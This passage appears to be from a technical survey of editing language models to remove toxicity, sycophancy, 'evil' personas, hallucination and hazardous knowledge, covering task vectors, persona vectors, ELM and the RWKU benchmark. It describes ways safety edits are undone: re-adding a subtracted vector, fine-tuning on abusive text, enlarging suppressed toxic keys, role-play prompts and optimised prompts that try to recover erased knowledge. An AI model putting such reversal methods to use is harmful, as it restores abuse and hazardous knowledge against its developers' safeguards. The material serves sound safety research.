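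They recommend this alternative when a model already shows the unwanted behaviour strongly. In their image tests, subtraction reduced accuracy less on tasks where fine-tuning had improved it only a little, probably because τ then gives a less clear direction. GPT-2 was a good candidate for subtraction because training on toxic comments raised its share of toxic texts from 4.8% to 57%. The same training could raise that share much less in a model that already wrote toxic texts most of the time.

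The method doesn't require identifying the abusive pages in GPT-2's original training data, but it does require examples of toxic text and, in this case, people's ratings of how toxic each one was. That is considerably more than ESD needs to erase nudity, which is a single word. The ratings also define the concept. With a threshold of 0.8, the task vector is based on the most blatantly toxic comments, and a threshold of 0.5 would produce a different vector from the same collection.

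### Sampling error

Out of 1,000 texts, 4.8% is 48 and 0.8% is 8. For a share p of n independent texts, the standard error is

√( p(1 − p) / n )

which gives 0.68 percentage points for the original model and 0.28 for the edited one. The difference of 4.0 points has a standard error of 0.73, so it is more than five standard errors from zero and chance is a very unlikely explanation. The size of the effect is less certain. Ilharco and colleagues describe it as a sixfold reduction, but a 95% interval for the ratio runs from about 3 to 13.

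The evidence that subtraction works better than training on non-toxic comments is weaker. Subtraction produced 8 toxic texts and the training produced 18. The difference of 1.0 percentage point has a standard error of 0.51, which makes it borderline significant by the usual standard.

The same calculation helps with the smaller models:

| Model | Toxic texts: before → after | Difference in standard errors | Perplexity: before → after |
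|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 3.7% → 2.5% | 1.5 | 25.2 → 25.3 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 4.3% → 1.8% | 3.3 | 18.5 → 18.9 |
| GPT-2 Large | 4.8% → 0.8% | 5.5 | 16.4 → 16.9 |

Ilharco and colleagues conclude that subtraction works better on larger models. The figures fit this, although the result for GPT-2 Small could be due to chance, and a random vector lowered that model's share of toxic texts to 3.2%. Subtraction also raised its perplexity by only 0.1, so if they chose λ by the same rule, the search may have stopped at its upper limit of 1, and a stronger edit might have done more.

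These standard errors reflect only the randomness in generating texts from one opening, and a different opening could give different results. Ilharco and colleagues report similar results with other openings. They also tested the models on RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of prompts from the internet, by generating 25 continuations of each prompt and recording the highest toxicity score from a different classifier, Perspective. Subtraction lowered these scores as well, with little change in perplexity for GPT-2 Large, but there was still much room for improvement on the 1,200 most challenging prompts.

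### What the toxicity score measures

Detoxify's reliability depends on the comments and human ratings used to train it. It comes in several versions, one of them trained on Civil Comments, which also supplied the examples for the edit. Ilharco and colleagues do not state which version they used. If they used the Civil Comments version, the edit and the test share a definition of toxicity, and both would miss any form of abuse that the raters overlooked. Fewer flagged texts would then show that the edit reduces toxicity as those raters understood it.

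Toxicity classifiers can miss abuse that contains no offensive words. "You people always find an excuse" is an insult in many conversations, though each word is harmless. An edited model that had learned to phrase insults more politely would score better even if its output were just as hostile. Reading a sample of the texts that the classifier passed would help rule this out.

Classifiers can also mistake harmless text for toxic text, which can harm the people whom abuse targets. Words such as "gay" and "Muslim" occur often in abusive comments, so a classifier can come to treat the words themselves as signs of toxicity. This kind of unintended bias is well known, and the 2019 paper that Ilharco and colleagues cite for Civil Comments is about measuring it. Some classifiers make the same mistake with text in a minority's dialect.

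The edit can go wrong in the same way. If the toxic comments made "gay" more likely, subtracting the task vector makes the word less likely, even when a gay user writes about his own life. The perplexity test would hardly detect this, because WikiText-103 consists of encyclopaedia articles. A developer could check for this by measuring perplexity separately on text by and about the groups concerned.

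Some evidence suggests that what a model learns as toxicity includes harmless words. In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) trained a simple classifier to recognise toxic comments from the internal state of GPT-2 Medium, and it was right for 94% of held-out comments. They then looked for weights that point in the same direction as the classifier and listed the words these weights make more likely. Most were obscenities and insults, but the list also included "unacceptable", "nonsense", "breasts" and "girlfriends". Lee and colleagues attribute the gendered words to the data and the model. An edit that suppressed every word on the list would interfere with medical advice and with strongly worded but legitimate criticism.

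### Shared components in Llama 2

GPT-2 Large is small by later standards. Damirchi, Abbasnejad and colleagues (2025), in *Decomposing Task Vectors for Refined Model Editing*, tried the method on Llama-2-7B, a model with seven billion weights that Meta released in 2023. They fine-tuned it on toxic text from RealToxicityPrompts and ToxiGen. ToxiGen, a dataset designed for detecting implicit hate speech, contains about 250,000 machine-generated statements, both toxic and harmless.

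Damirchi and colleagues argue that plain subtraction fails because a toxic task vector contains more than toxicity. Toxic comments are also English sentences, so learning to write them changes some of the same parts of the model as learning to write other text. Their method, DeVec, splits the task vector into a part shared with other task vectors and a part unique to it, and subtracts only the unique part.

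A task vector contains one matrix of weight changes for each weight matrix in the model, and the method treats each matrix separately:

1. The developer collects other fine-tuned versions of the same model and computes their task vectors. Damirchi and colleagues used seven that other people had published, including versions trained on physics problems and on questions about the Roman Empire.
2. For every task vector i, the program computes a projection Pᵢ. This leaves alone the directions in which the vector changes the layer's output and removes all others.
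3. It multiplies the projections together. A direction that all the vectors share passes through unchanged and has an eigenvalue of 1. A direction that one of them lacks disappears and has an eigenvalue of 0.
4. Directions with eigenvalues above 0.85 count as shared, since real task vectors never line up perfectly. With two vectors, this threshold allows an angle of up to about 23 degrees.
5. The program projects the toxic matrix W onto the shared directions and subtracts the result from W. What remains is the unique part.

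Suppose a layer's output has three directions. The toxic vector changes the first and second, and the physics vector changes the first and third. Only the first direction remains after both projections. If one column of the toxic matrix is (3, 2, 0), its shared part is (3, 0, 0) and its unique part is (0, 2, 0). Plain subtraction would also remove the 3, which the model may need for physics.

The calculation requires task vectors that affect only some of the directions. Training all of a model's weights can spread the change over every direction, and the projection then removes nothing. If all the other vectors covered every direction, the whole toxic vector would count as shared, unless the developer first discarded the weakest directions.

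Damirchi and colleagues measured toxicity on both collections and used control tasks to test the model on mathematics (GSM8K), reasoning (BBH), exam questions (MMLU) and questions in several languages (TyDiQA). These are their results for the original model and three ways of editing it. Lower toxicity and higher control-task scores are better.

| Llama-2-7B | ToxiGen | RealToxicityPrompts | GSM8K | BBH | MMLU | TyDiQA | Control average |
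|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 79.1 | 51.4 | 14.6 | 39.0 | 41.7 | 48.1 | 35.9 |
| Plain subtraction | 73.1 | 17.3 | 14.7 | 30.1 | 37.8 | 43.4 | 31.5 |
| Model Surgery | 39.9 | 5.2 | 14.4 | 37.7 | 41.7 | 45.6 | 34.9 |
| Unique part only (DeVec) | 32.1 | 5.9 | 14.9 and 14.5 | 37.8 and 36.3 | 39.5 and 39.7 | 44.4 and 48.1 | 34.2 and 34.7 |

The last row has two figures for each control task because each collection produced a separate toxic vector. Model Surgery is a rival method that trains classifiers on the model's internal states and uses them to choose which rows of the weight matrices to change. Three other methods, whose results Damirchi and colleagues took from an earlier paper, left the ToxiGen score at 53.5 or higher.

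Plain subtraction cut the RealToxicityPrompts score by two thirds but lowered the ToxiGen score by only 6 points. Perhaps subtraction reduces open abuse more than implicit abuse, though the two datasets also differ in other ways. Either way, an edit can look effective on one toxicity test and nearly useless on another, and the GPT-2 experiment did not test for implicit hate.

It also did more harm than the GPT-2 results suggested. Most of the loss was in reasoning, where the score fell from 39.0 to 30.1. Ilharco and colleagues had limited how much perplexity rose on Wikipedia articles, but a model can still predict such articles well while getting worse at solving problems.

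Subtracting only the unique part made the model much less toxic and did less damage. Toxicity on ToxiGen fell by 47 points, a relative reduction of 59%, though Damirchi and colleagues call it a 47% reduction. Model Surgery did slightly better on RealToxicityPrompts and about as well on the control tasks.

Some of DeVec's advantage may come from tuning. Damirchi and colleagues chose a threshold of 0.85 because it worked well in their experiments. A threshold of 0.8 left more toxicity in the model, while too high a threshold reduced performance on the control tasks more when they subtracted strongly. The choice of other task vectors also matters. Performance on the control tasks fell most when they compared the toxic vector with only two others, both from chat models, and fell less as the pool grew.

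A larger pool requires other people's fine-tuned models, which are plentiful for Llama 2 but may not exist for a new or private model. The vectors in the pool should also be unrelated to toxicity. Damirchi and colleagues describe theirs as unrelated, but their list includes Meta's chat model and an "uncensored" version, and the fine-tuning of both may well have changed how Llama handles offensive text. If so, the program could classify some of the toxicity as shared and fail to remove it.

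### When negation works in theory

For subtraction to be safe, the model must behave as before on everything outside the target. Ortiz-Jimenez, Favero and Frossard (2023), in *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space*, call the general version of this condition weight disentanglement. Let f(x; θ) be the output of a model with weights θ for an input x, and let D be the set of inputs that belong to the target task. For a single subtraction, the condition is

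f(x; θ₀ − λτ) = f(x; θ₀) for every x outside D

When several task vectors are applied, the condition allows each to change the model's output only on inputs from its own task. This rules out damage to other tasks but does not guarantee forgetting, since a model could meet the condition and still perform the target task well.

Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues studied CLIP networks, which match images with texts. These networks came close to meeting the condition when the changes to their weights were small, but did much worse when the researchers added more than the full task vectors. A network with random weights did not meet the condition at all, so the ability to meet it seems to develop during the original training.

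They also tested whether a first-order expansion can explain why task arithmetic works. They replaced the model with a linearised version,

f(x; θ₀) + τᵀ∇f(x; θ₀)

in which doubling τ exactly doubles its effect. The fine-tuned models lost a good deal of accuracy on their own tasks when linearised in this way, so fine-tuning must have used effects that the expansion leaves out.

The linearised version was better at forgetting, however. In tests on eight image tasks, where the model had to keep 95% of its ImageNet accuracy, subtraction lowered the largest model's average accuracy on the target tasks from 64.4% to 18.0%. Applying the same task vectors to the linearised model lowered it to 12.1%, and fine-tuning the linearised model from the start lowered it to 7.9%. Subtraction therefore works better on a model for which the straight-line argument holds, although that argument does not fully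 explain why subtraction works.

Toxicity fits this theory less well than image classification does. Photographs of traffic signs and satellite images belong to separate tasks, but a language model's input is the text so far, and the same text can belong both to D and to ordinary conversation. For example, "My neighbour is such a" can continue with an insult or a compliment, and an edit that changes the probability of the insult must also change that of the compliment.

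Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enforcing Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic*, look for the cause of disentanglement. Under the first-order expansion, a task vector leaves another task alone if

τᵀ∇f(x; θ₀) = 0

for every input x of that task, which is the orthogonality condition again. They prove that this holds when the two tasks rely on separate features of the model, meaning separate columns of its weight matrices. It generally breaks down when tasks share a feature. They accept that real tasks often do, and propose adding a penalty during fine-tuning that makes the columns of each weight change orthogonal to one another. The developer has to apply this while training the toxic copy, whereas DeVec can work with a task vector that already exists.

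Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *When is Task Vector Provably Effective for Model Editing?*, prove results without the straight-line assumption, but for a much simpler model. It has a single layer and sorts inputs into two classes according to which of two opposite patterns appears more often. Let μ₁ and μ₂ be the patterns for two tasks, each with length 1, and let α = μ₁ᵀμ₂ measure how far the tasks agree. The merged model has the weights

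θ₀ + τ₁ + λτ₂

and the aim is to keep the first task while forgetting the second. With unrelated tasks (α = 0), the proof guarantees this for λ ≤ 0, as long as λ is not too far below zero. With contradictory tasks (α < 0), it works for a range of negative λ. With tasks that agree (α > 0), the proof finds a suitable λ only when α is small, and even then λ is zero or slightly positive, so the result does not support subtraction at all.

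Li and colleagues checked this on handwritten digits coloured red or green. Both tasks were to tell odd digits from even ones, and they agreed or conflicted depending on how colour was related to parity.

| Relation between the tasks | Best λ for forgetting | Accuracy on the task to keep | Accuracy on the task to forget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated | −0.6 | 95.0% | 50.3% |
| In agreement | 0 | 95.2% | 90.5% |
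| Contradictory | −1.0 | 94.2% | 5.0% |

When the tasks agreed, no value of λ made the model forget one and keep the other. Writing toxic comments and writing civil ones probably agree in many respects, such as grammar and slang. This would help explain why plain subtraction damaged Llama 2.

A model with 5.0% accuracy can still tell odd digits from even ones, and anyone can recover its knowledge by reversing its answers. A model that had never learned the task would score about 50% by guessing. The 50.3% for unrelated tasks is therefore closer to forgetting than the 5.0%, even though the lower figure may look like the best result in the table.

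The theorem also assumes an easier starting point than developers have. In the proof, θ₀ consists of random weights, so the model has learned neither task before fine-tuning. When the tasks are unrelated, λ = 0 already counts as successful forgetting, because the model never learned the second task. GPT-2 could already produce toxic text before fine-tuning, and the proof does not cover removing a behaviour that θ₀ already contains.

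### Toxic vectors that preference training left in place

A model with a lower toxicity score may still be able to produce toxic text. Lee and colleagues examined whether this is true after preference training, which teaches a model to favour one continuation of a text over another. They used direct preference optimisation (DPO) to train GPT-2 Medium on generated pairs of toxic and non-toxic continuations. The model's average toxicity score on 1,199 prompts that tend to provoke toxic text fell from 0.453 to 0.208.

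To see what had changed, they looked at the parts of the network that make toxic words more likely. In each layer, part of the calculation adds up thousands of fixed vectors:

Σ mᵢvᵢ, with mᵢ = σ(xᵀkᵢ)

Here x is the model's internal state and σ is a fixed function. The value vector vᵢ makes certain words more or less likely, and the key vector kᵢ determines how strongly a given state activates it. Lee and colleagues had already found value vectors that promote obscenities and insults.

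These vectors hardly changed during the training: every set of weights that Lee and colleagues compared had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its original version. Instead, many tiny changes in earlier layers had shifted the model's internal state so that it activated the toxic vectors less. When Lee and colleagues multiplied the keys of seven toxic vectors by ten, the toxicity score returned to 0.458, slightly above its value before the training, and perplexity barely changed, which showed that the training had suppressed toxicity without removing it.

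Subtracting a task vector may change a model differently from DPO. Lee and colleagues suspect that DPO's changes were small and widespread because it penalises departures from the original model. The ordinary fine-tuning that produces a task vector has no such penalty, so it could change the toxic vectors themselves. A researcher could check this by comparing those vectors in GPT-2 Medium before and after subtraction, and then enlarging the same seven keys.

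Anyone who has the task vector can easily reverse the subtraction, because adding λτ to the edited weights restores the original model exactly. Someone who has only the edited weights could try to restore the toxic behaviour by fine-tuning them on abusive comments, which are not hard to find.

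## Removing traits and knowledge from language models given a description

Ilharco and colleagues could subtract toxicity from GPT-2 because a public dataset of comments rated for toxicity already existed. For sycophancy, or for a hazardous topic that has only recently caused concern, a developer may have only a sentence describing what to remove. Several methods start from that sentence, or from a topic's name, and use a language model to write some or all of the examples of the behaviour.

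### Two fine-tunings in opposite directions

In *Steering Language Models with Weight Arithmetic*, Constanza Fierro and Fabien Roger proposed contrastive weight arithmetic in 2025. The developer briefly fine-tunes one copy of the model to show a trait and another to show its opposite. The difference between the two copies then takes the place of the ordinary task vector. If θ₊ has the weights of the copy with the trait and θ₋ those of its opposite, the edited model is

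θ₀ − λ( θ₊ − θ₋ )

A plus sign in front of λ would strengthen the trait.

Subtracting the weight changes from the second fine-tuning cancels whatever the two sets of examples have in common. Suppose that training on flattering answers changes two weights by (0.4, 0.3), and training on frank answers to the same questions changes them by (−0.2, 0.3). The second weight changed because both sets consist of short, chatty replies. Subtracting an ordinary task vector, which includes that 0.3, would make the model less chatty as well as less flattering. The contrastive vector is (0.6, 0), so subtracting it does not change the second weight.

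However, any other difference between the two sets stays in the vector. If the flattering answers are also longer, subtracting the vector will shorten the model's answers.

In *C-ΔΘ*, Kasliwal, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) trained two copies of a model on the same harmful requests, one to begin its answers with a stock refusal and the other with a stock phrase of compliance. They then subtracted the second copy's weights from the first's and added the difference to the original model. On Llama 3.1 8B, this raised the share of crime-related requests that the model refused from 42.2% to 86.0%, but it also raised the share of harmless requests refused from 1.2% to 15.4%. When they trained only the parts of the network most involved in refusing, under 5% of the weights, the model refused 83.6% of crime-related requests and 2.6% of harmless ones.

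Even the narrower edit had effects well beyond crime. On a separate test set, it raised the model's refusal rate for sexual requests from 67.5% to 97.5%. The two copies were trained on identical requests and differed only in whether they refused, so the vector mostly encoded refusal in general. To make the edit specific to crime, a developer would have to make crime the difference between the two training sets.

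### Persona vectors

A persona vector is a direction in a model's internal state that corresponds to a trait. Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced the idea in 2025. As the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, the procedure needs only a description of the trait in ordinary language. The description can be very short. *Steering at the Source* (2026) defines sycophancy as putting the user's satisfaction first "by emphasizing praise and agreement". The remaining steps are automatic:

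1. A language model turns the description into instructions that call for the trait, instructions that call for its opposite, and questions that might bring it out.
2. The target model answers the questions under both kinds of instruction. Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, used 20 questions and five wordings of the instruction, which gave 100 answers per trait.
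3. A judge, also a language model, scores every answer from 0 to 100 for the intended behaviour and for coherence. The program discards answers that score too low on either.
4. The program records the model's internal state at one layer, averages it over the words of each answer and then over each group of answers, and subtracts one average from the other.

With h(x) for the averaged state during answer x, the persona vector is

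v = mean of h(x) over answers with the trait − mean of h(x) over answers without it

To suppress the trait, the program subtracts αv from the state at that layer whenever the model processes a token. If v is (2, 0) and α is 0.5, a state of (2.5, 4) becomes (1.5, 4). The weights don't change, so anyone who runs the model can skip this step, as they can with Safe Latent Diffusion.

Perin, Boscaini and colleagues (2026), in *Training-Free Task Vectors for LLM Behavioral Control*, convert such a vector into a permanent change to the weights without any fine-tuning. Let W be a matrix in the model, s the trait's vector scaled to length 1, and μ the average input that W receives while the model writes the examples. A singular value decomposition splits W into input directions vᵢ with strengths σᵢ. The change is then

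T = s · ( Σ sign(μᵀvᵢ) σᵢ vᵢ )ᵀ

and the edited matrix is W − αT. T has the same overall size as W, so α gives the size of the edit as a fraction of the original matrix. For the average input, Tμ always points in the direction of the trait, and subtracting it pushes the model away from the trait.

There is no such guarantee for other inputs. Suppose that W has strengths 2 and 1 along its two axes, μ is (1, 1) and s is (1, 0). Then T = [ 2 1 ; 0 0 ], and with α = 0.1 the edit moves the output for μ by −0.3 along the trait's direction. It doesn't change the output for (1, −2), and it moves the output for (−1, −1) by +0.3, towards the trait. A persona vector applied during generation shifts every state equally, whereas the effect of this edit depends on how closely the input resembles those in the examples.

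### Suppressing evil, hallucination and sycophancy

Perin and colleagues compared these methods on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, two openly released chat models. The three traits were evil, hallucination (making up facts) and sycophancy. A language model scored each trait from 0 to 100, and the control tasks were MMLU (exam questions) and GSM8K (mathematics). Steer2Edit is an earlier method that also writes steering vectors into the weights. The table gives the results for Llama. It shows a range of scores for each control task because each trait required a separate edit.

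| Llama 3.1 8B | Evil | Hallucination | Sycophancy | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the edit | 95.4 | 97.5 | 92.1 | 68.3 | 77.1 |
| Persona vector during generation | 58.7 | 79.1 | 53.7 | 67.2–68.7 | 74.9–77.3 |
| Ordinary task vector | 8.6 | 26.0 | 32.3 | 67.0–67.6 | 75.6–76.7 |
| Contrastive weight arithmetic | 1.6 | 3.3 | 24.9 | 64.2–68.4 | 0.3–77.6 |
| Steer2Edit | 0.1 | 5.3 | 5.3 | 62.2–64.4 | 72.8–77.1 |
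| Training-free task vector | 0.5 | 1.9 | 14.6 | 68.3–68.5 | 76.7–78.5 |

The contrastive vector suppressed all three traits more than the ordinary task vector did, which supports the case for a second fine-tuning. But subtracting hallucination this way reduced the mathematics score from 77.1 to 0.3, and adding it reduced the score to 36.1. Subtraction may have done so much damage because the copy trained against making things up learned to avoid giving definite answers, which mathematics problems require. The MMLU score fell by only four points, perhaps because the model just has to choose among given options, so a developer who checked only MMLU would have missed the damage.

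Persona vectors were the weakest method here, although they did better on Qwen, where the score for evil fell from 69.9 to 12.8. Perin and colleagues were comparing their own method with others, so an independent team might tune the other methods better.

The starting scores in the suppression test also need explaining. In a companion test, which aimed to strengthen the traits, the same Llama model started at 0 for evil, 17.0 for hallucination and 3.6 for sycophancy. Its MMLU and GSM8K scores were identical in both tests, so presumably the weights were the same and the suppression test used a prompt that asked for the trait. If so, the experiment shows that an edited model resists instructions to flatter. It doesn't show much about the milder sycophancy that users complain of, because the unprompted model scored only 3.6 out of 100, which left an edit almost nothing to remove.

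### Other tests of persona vectors in 2026

Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026), in *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, built persona vectors for 53 traits in two models, Qwen3-8B and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. They added the vectors but did not systematically test subtracting them. Sycophancy and hallucination were among the traits that increased readily in both models. They sorted the traits by whether a model already showed them strongly and whether steering could amplify them. Every trait of a capable assistant, such as resourcefulness, was already strong. Developers normally want to remove behaviours that a model already shows, and amplification reveals least about those.

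Moskvoretskii and colleagues followed four traits, including evil and sycophancy, through the training of OLMo-3-7B, a model whose developers published copies from many stages of its training. They could extract working vectors after only 0.22% of the first and longest stage, in which the model learns from general text, and these vectors also worked on the finished chat model. The evil and sycophancy vectors had less effect as training went on, mostly because of a later stage, preference training, but they still worked. Lee and colleagues had similarly found that preference training reduced GPT-2's toxic output but left its toxic vectors in place.

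The earliest vectors had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with those from the end of the same stage, so quite different directions can produce the same trait. *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026) reports a related result for suppressing sycophancy, using vectors for general roles such as a sceptic or a judge instead of a vector for sycophancy itself. The best role vectors achieved 68% of the targeted vector's reduction in sycophancy on Gemma and 98% on Qwen, even though they pointed in largely different directions from it. The reduction was measured by the scores each model assigned to possible answers.

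That makes it hard to treat a persona vector as the place where the model stores a trait. Subtracting one direction may leave others that still produce flattery, so a low score after steering is evidence only that the trait was suppressed. In a safety check, the role vectors caused no new errors on 16 factual questions, but *Playing Devil's Advocate* did not test whether the model kept its general abilities.

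### Erasing knowledge with an expert and a novice prompt

Removing knowledge calls for a different kind of target, because a model that has forgotten a subject should still write sensible English when asked about it. Gandikota, Feucht and colleagues (2024) define this target in *Erasing Conceptual Knowledge from Language Models* by adapting the idea behind ESD, which divides a picture's probability by the model's own estimate of the probability that it shows the concept. Their method, Erasure of Language Memory (ELM), uses one prompt that introduces a text as written by an expert in the subject and another that introduces it as written by a novice.

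For each possible next word w after a text x, the target probability is

P′(w | x) ∝ P(w | x) · [ P(w | novice, x) / P(w | expert, x) ]^η

where P is the original model and η the erasure strength. The model never has to answer whether a text shows expertise. By Bayes' rule, the bracket is proportional to how much more likely the model considers the novice than the expert, judging by the text and its next word. With an empty prompt in place of the novice, the formula would have the same form as ESD's. The novice prompt adds a positive description of how the edited model should write.

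Take a question about the name of Harry Potter's owl, which is Hedwig, and suppose that the model considers only three answers:

| Answer | Original | Expert prompt | Novice prompt | Target, η = 1 | Target, η = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedwig | 80% | 90% | 30% | 16% | 1% |
| Snowy | 5% | 2% | 20% | 29% | 46% |
| Max | 15% | 8% | 50% | 55% | 54% |

The model rarely gives the right answer, and its wrong answers are plausible rather than nonsensical. The result depends on how well the model can imitate a novice. If the original model answered "Hedwig" 90% of the time under both prompts, the ratio would be 1 and training would not change that answer's score.

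Gandikota and colleagues train small added matrices in the early layers to match this target. A second training term keeps the model's predictions on other texts unchanged. For smaller models, a third term trains on passages generated with the formula, to keep the writing fluent.

ELM borrows ESD's principle, but it needs more than the subject's name. It applies the formula to the words of existing documents, so it needs texts about the subject. Gandikota and colleagues used 5,000 passages on biosecurity, 1,000 on cybersecurity and 3,000 from the Harry Potter novels, each up to 700 characters long. ELM also needs unrelated texts for the formula's second term.

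The main test was WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions about biosecurity and cybersecurity that stand in for hazardous knowledge. Guessing would give 25%.

| Model | Biosecurity: before → after | Cybersecurity: before → after | MMLU: before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 64.4% → 29.7% | 44.3% → 27.2% | 58.5% → 56.6% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 71.3% → 32.2% | 46.7% → 27.2% | 63.7% → 61.6% |
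| Qwen2.5-32B | 82.7% → 33.1% | 61.8% → 27.1% | 80.8% → 78.4% |

Scores near 25% could mean that the model has lost the knowledge or that it no longer answers properly. Gandikota and colleagues therefore trained simple classifiers to look for the right answers in Zephyr's internal states, and these also did little better than chance. An attack that optimised extra prompt text for 5,000 steps failed to recover the knowledge. Both results are stronger evidence of removal than the multiple-choice scores.

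Replacing ELM's target with a random one tests whether the model's own judgement contributes anything. On Zephyr, the random target lowered biosecurity accuracy only to 57.9%. It lowered cybersecurity accuracy to 28.7%, almost as low as with ELM, so the low score there is weak evidence that the expert and novice prompts matter. However, the random target made the model's answers incoherent.

In a later comparison, *LLM Unlearning Without an Expert Curated Dataset*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) ran ELM on Llama 3 8B Instruct with the expert-made biosecurity texts. Accuracy fell from 71.0% to 56.7%, a much smaller drop than in the original result. They had searched for settings that balanced forgetting against general ability. A result like the original would have scored well by that measure, so they apparently missed it. On Mistral-7B, ELM removed most of the hazardous knowledge, but accuracy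 on ordinary college biology also fell from 72.9% to 46.3%. Gandikota and colleagues had reported only slight losses in related subjects on Zephyr, though they name damage to neighbouring concepts as a limitation.

Whether the claim about fluency holds also depends on the model. Fluency was measured by perplexity under a second language model, where lower scores indicate more natural text. On Zephyr, ELM scored 10.9 and a rival method 24.8. On Llama 3 8B Instruct, the rival method did better, scoring 3.0 against 7.4 for ELM.

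### Only a person's name

*RWKU* (Jin, Cao and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark that supplies no texts to forget or keep. A developer receives a model and an instruction such as "Forgetting Stephen King", usually with a short description identifying the person. Jin and colleagues withhold the texts because it is difficult to find every page about a well-known person, and because handing over private or copyrighted material for unlearning could leak it again.

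One suggestion is to have the original model write about the person to be forgotten, then apply existing unlearning methods to that text. *Graceful Forgetting in Generative Language Models* (2025) does much the same with a model's answers to a set of questions. Self-written texts have the advantage of covering things the model knows, but they can leave out other facts it knows.

The 200 targets are famous people, which makes it likely that any large model knows about them. To write the questions, GPT-4 used each person's Wikipedia page, and Jin and colleagues kept only those that Llama 3 8B could answer before the edit. The benchmark has 13,131 of these in three forms:

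- 3,268 sentences with a gap to fill
- 2,879 direct questions
- 6,984 prompts designed to get round the unlearning, for instance by asking the model to play a role

Another 11,379 questions concern related people and things that the model should still know, chosen from the links on each person's page.

Jin and colleagues tested six methods for removing knowledge of a person from Llama 3 and Phi-3. The edited models revealed more about the person in response to gap-filling and adversarial prompts than to direct questions, and tests for whether a text was in the training data still found traces of the person. Removing a person also damaged knowledge of closely related subjects, and removing many people at once could make the model collapse.

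Gradient ascent and prompting the model to act as though it had forgotten were among the better methods. Because a prompt doesn't change the model's weights, a model can score well on the benchmark by only suppressing what it knows.

People are also easier targets than sycophancy or toxicity. Jin and colleagues chose them because it is fairly clear which facts belong to a person, and the questions have checkable answers. The name of a habit of speech would give far less guidance about what to remove.

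### Textbooks written from a topic's name

A model asked to write about a topic tends to repeat the most obvious facts. Zhu and colleagues try to avoid this by making the model plan a textbook. Given only a topic such as "biosecurity", GPT-4o-mini divides it into 10 subfields. It then lists 20 points per subfield for each of four audiences, from primary-school pupils to doctoral students, for a total of 800. It writes five short chapters on each point, and the program keeps the 20,000 longest sentences.

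Zhu and colleagues compared this textbook with three other sources of texts to forget: the collection that experts assembled for WMDP, facts that GPT-4o-mini listed when given a keyword, and relevant passages that it picked out of large text collections. They used each source with three unlearning methods, including ELM, on Mistral-7B and Llama 3 8B, and scored the results by

U = −0.5 · S_f + 0.5 · S_r

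Here S_f is the percentage change in accuracy on the hazardous questions and S_r the average percentage change on general tests. An unedited model scores 0. Reducing the hazardous score to guessing with no other damage would give an average of about 32 for biosecurity and 22 for cybersecurity. Averaging the published scores over all six combinations of model and method gives:

| Source of the texts | Biosecurity | Cybersecurity |
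|---|---|---|
| Experts' collection | 22.4 | 15.0 |
| Model-written textbook | 17.8 | 17.3 |
| Facts listed from a keyword | 8.7 | 14.1 |
| Passages filtered from large collections | 14.5 | 7.4 |

The textbook was clearly better than the two low-effort alternatives. It did worse than the experts' texts on biosecurity and better on cybersecurity, though the cybersecurity lead disappears if one combination is excluded, in which the experts' texts ruined Mistral's mathematical ability. Texts labelled as expert can also do poorly. A second cybersecurity collection, which other researchers had made by downloading and filtering relevant pages, averaged only 4.3.

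For Harry Potter, the textbook worked better than excerpts from the novels. The test consists of questions about the story, and a textbook states facts about characters and plot directly, whereas a few thousand excerpts may mention many of them only in passing. Texts that explain a subject may therefore work better for unlearning knowledge of it than the texts the model learned it from. A simpler version that skipped the intermediate steps and wrote chapters straight from the title did worse.

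It is less clear whether a textbook separates a topic from related knowledge as well as an expert does. Material on biosecurity for primary-school pupils must contain a lot of ordinary biology. With one unlearning method, the textbook reduced Mistral's college biology score from 72.9% to 56.7%, while the experts' texts reduced it only to 69.7%. The same method gave the opposite result on Llama 3, which scored 73.4% with the textbook and 57.6% with the experts' texts.

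### The model's own idea of a trait

Generating examples takes little compute or time, and modest models are often good enough. Zhu and colleagues also got good textbooks from Mistral-7B. In *PERSONA* (2026), persona vectors worked about equally well whichever language model had written the instructions. For traits, testing can take more compute than writing the examples. Zeng and colleagues used roughly 10 GPU-hours per trait to try different layers and strengths. They suggest a quick first check that would cut the number of generated answers about thirtyfold.

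Whoever writes the examples also decides what the trait is. The definition of evil in *Steering at the Source* describes beings who "derive satisfaction from human pain", which fits a sadist better than a model that quietly helps a user cheat an elderly relative. The paper defines hallucination as fabricating facts to look knowledgeable. Many false statements by language models are probably plain mistakes, and an edit based on this definition might leave those untouched.

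The vectors themselves contain traces of such play-acting. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) compared persona vectors with thousands of simpler features that a separate program had found in a model's internal states. A feature for elaborate, dramatic prose was among the ten closest matches for both evil and hallucination, and the paper suggests that it may represent role-playing in general. If so, subtracting either vector could make the model worse at writing theatrical villains but do little to reduce real deception. However, the matches were loose, with every similarity below 0.4.

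Small differences in how sycophancy is described could change what the edit removes. Moskvoretskii and colleagues describe it as agreeing with the user regardless of correctness, while *Steering at the Source* emphasises praise. An edit based on praise might stop the model from congratulating a student who deserves it but still let it accept a user's wrong date for a battle. Moskvoretskii and colleagues also found that different ways of eliciting a trait all gave effective vectors but brought out different aspects of it, so an effective vector does not prove that the description captured what the developer meant.

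The program drops answers that the judge scores as showing the trait too weakly, which narrows the examples further. A vector for sycophancy therefore comes mainly from blatant flattery, much as Ilharco and colleagues' toxic vector came from the most abusive comments. The language model that scores the edited model may also count only blatant flattery as sycophancy, and would then miss one that still agrees with false claims in a neutral tone.

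Sometimes the model refuses to write any examples of the trait. This happened when Zeng and colleagues asked gpt-oss-20b to be evil, so they had nothing to average. They instead took a vector from a version of the model that someone else had fine-tuned to be less scrupulous. Adding this vector to the original model raised the average evil score to 61.6 out of 100, though scores varied enormously between answers. The original model therefore still had the trait, even though its refusal had prevented the method from extracting it.

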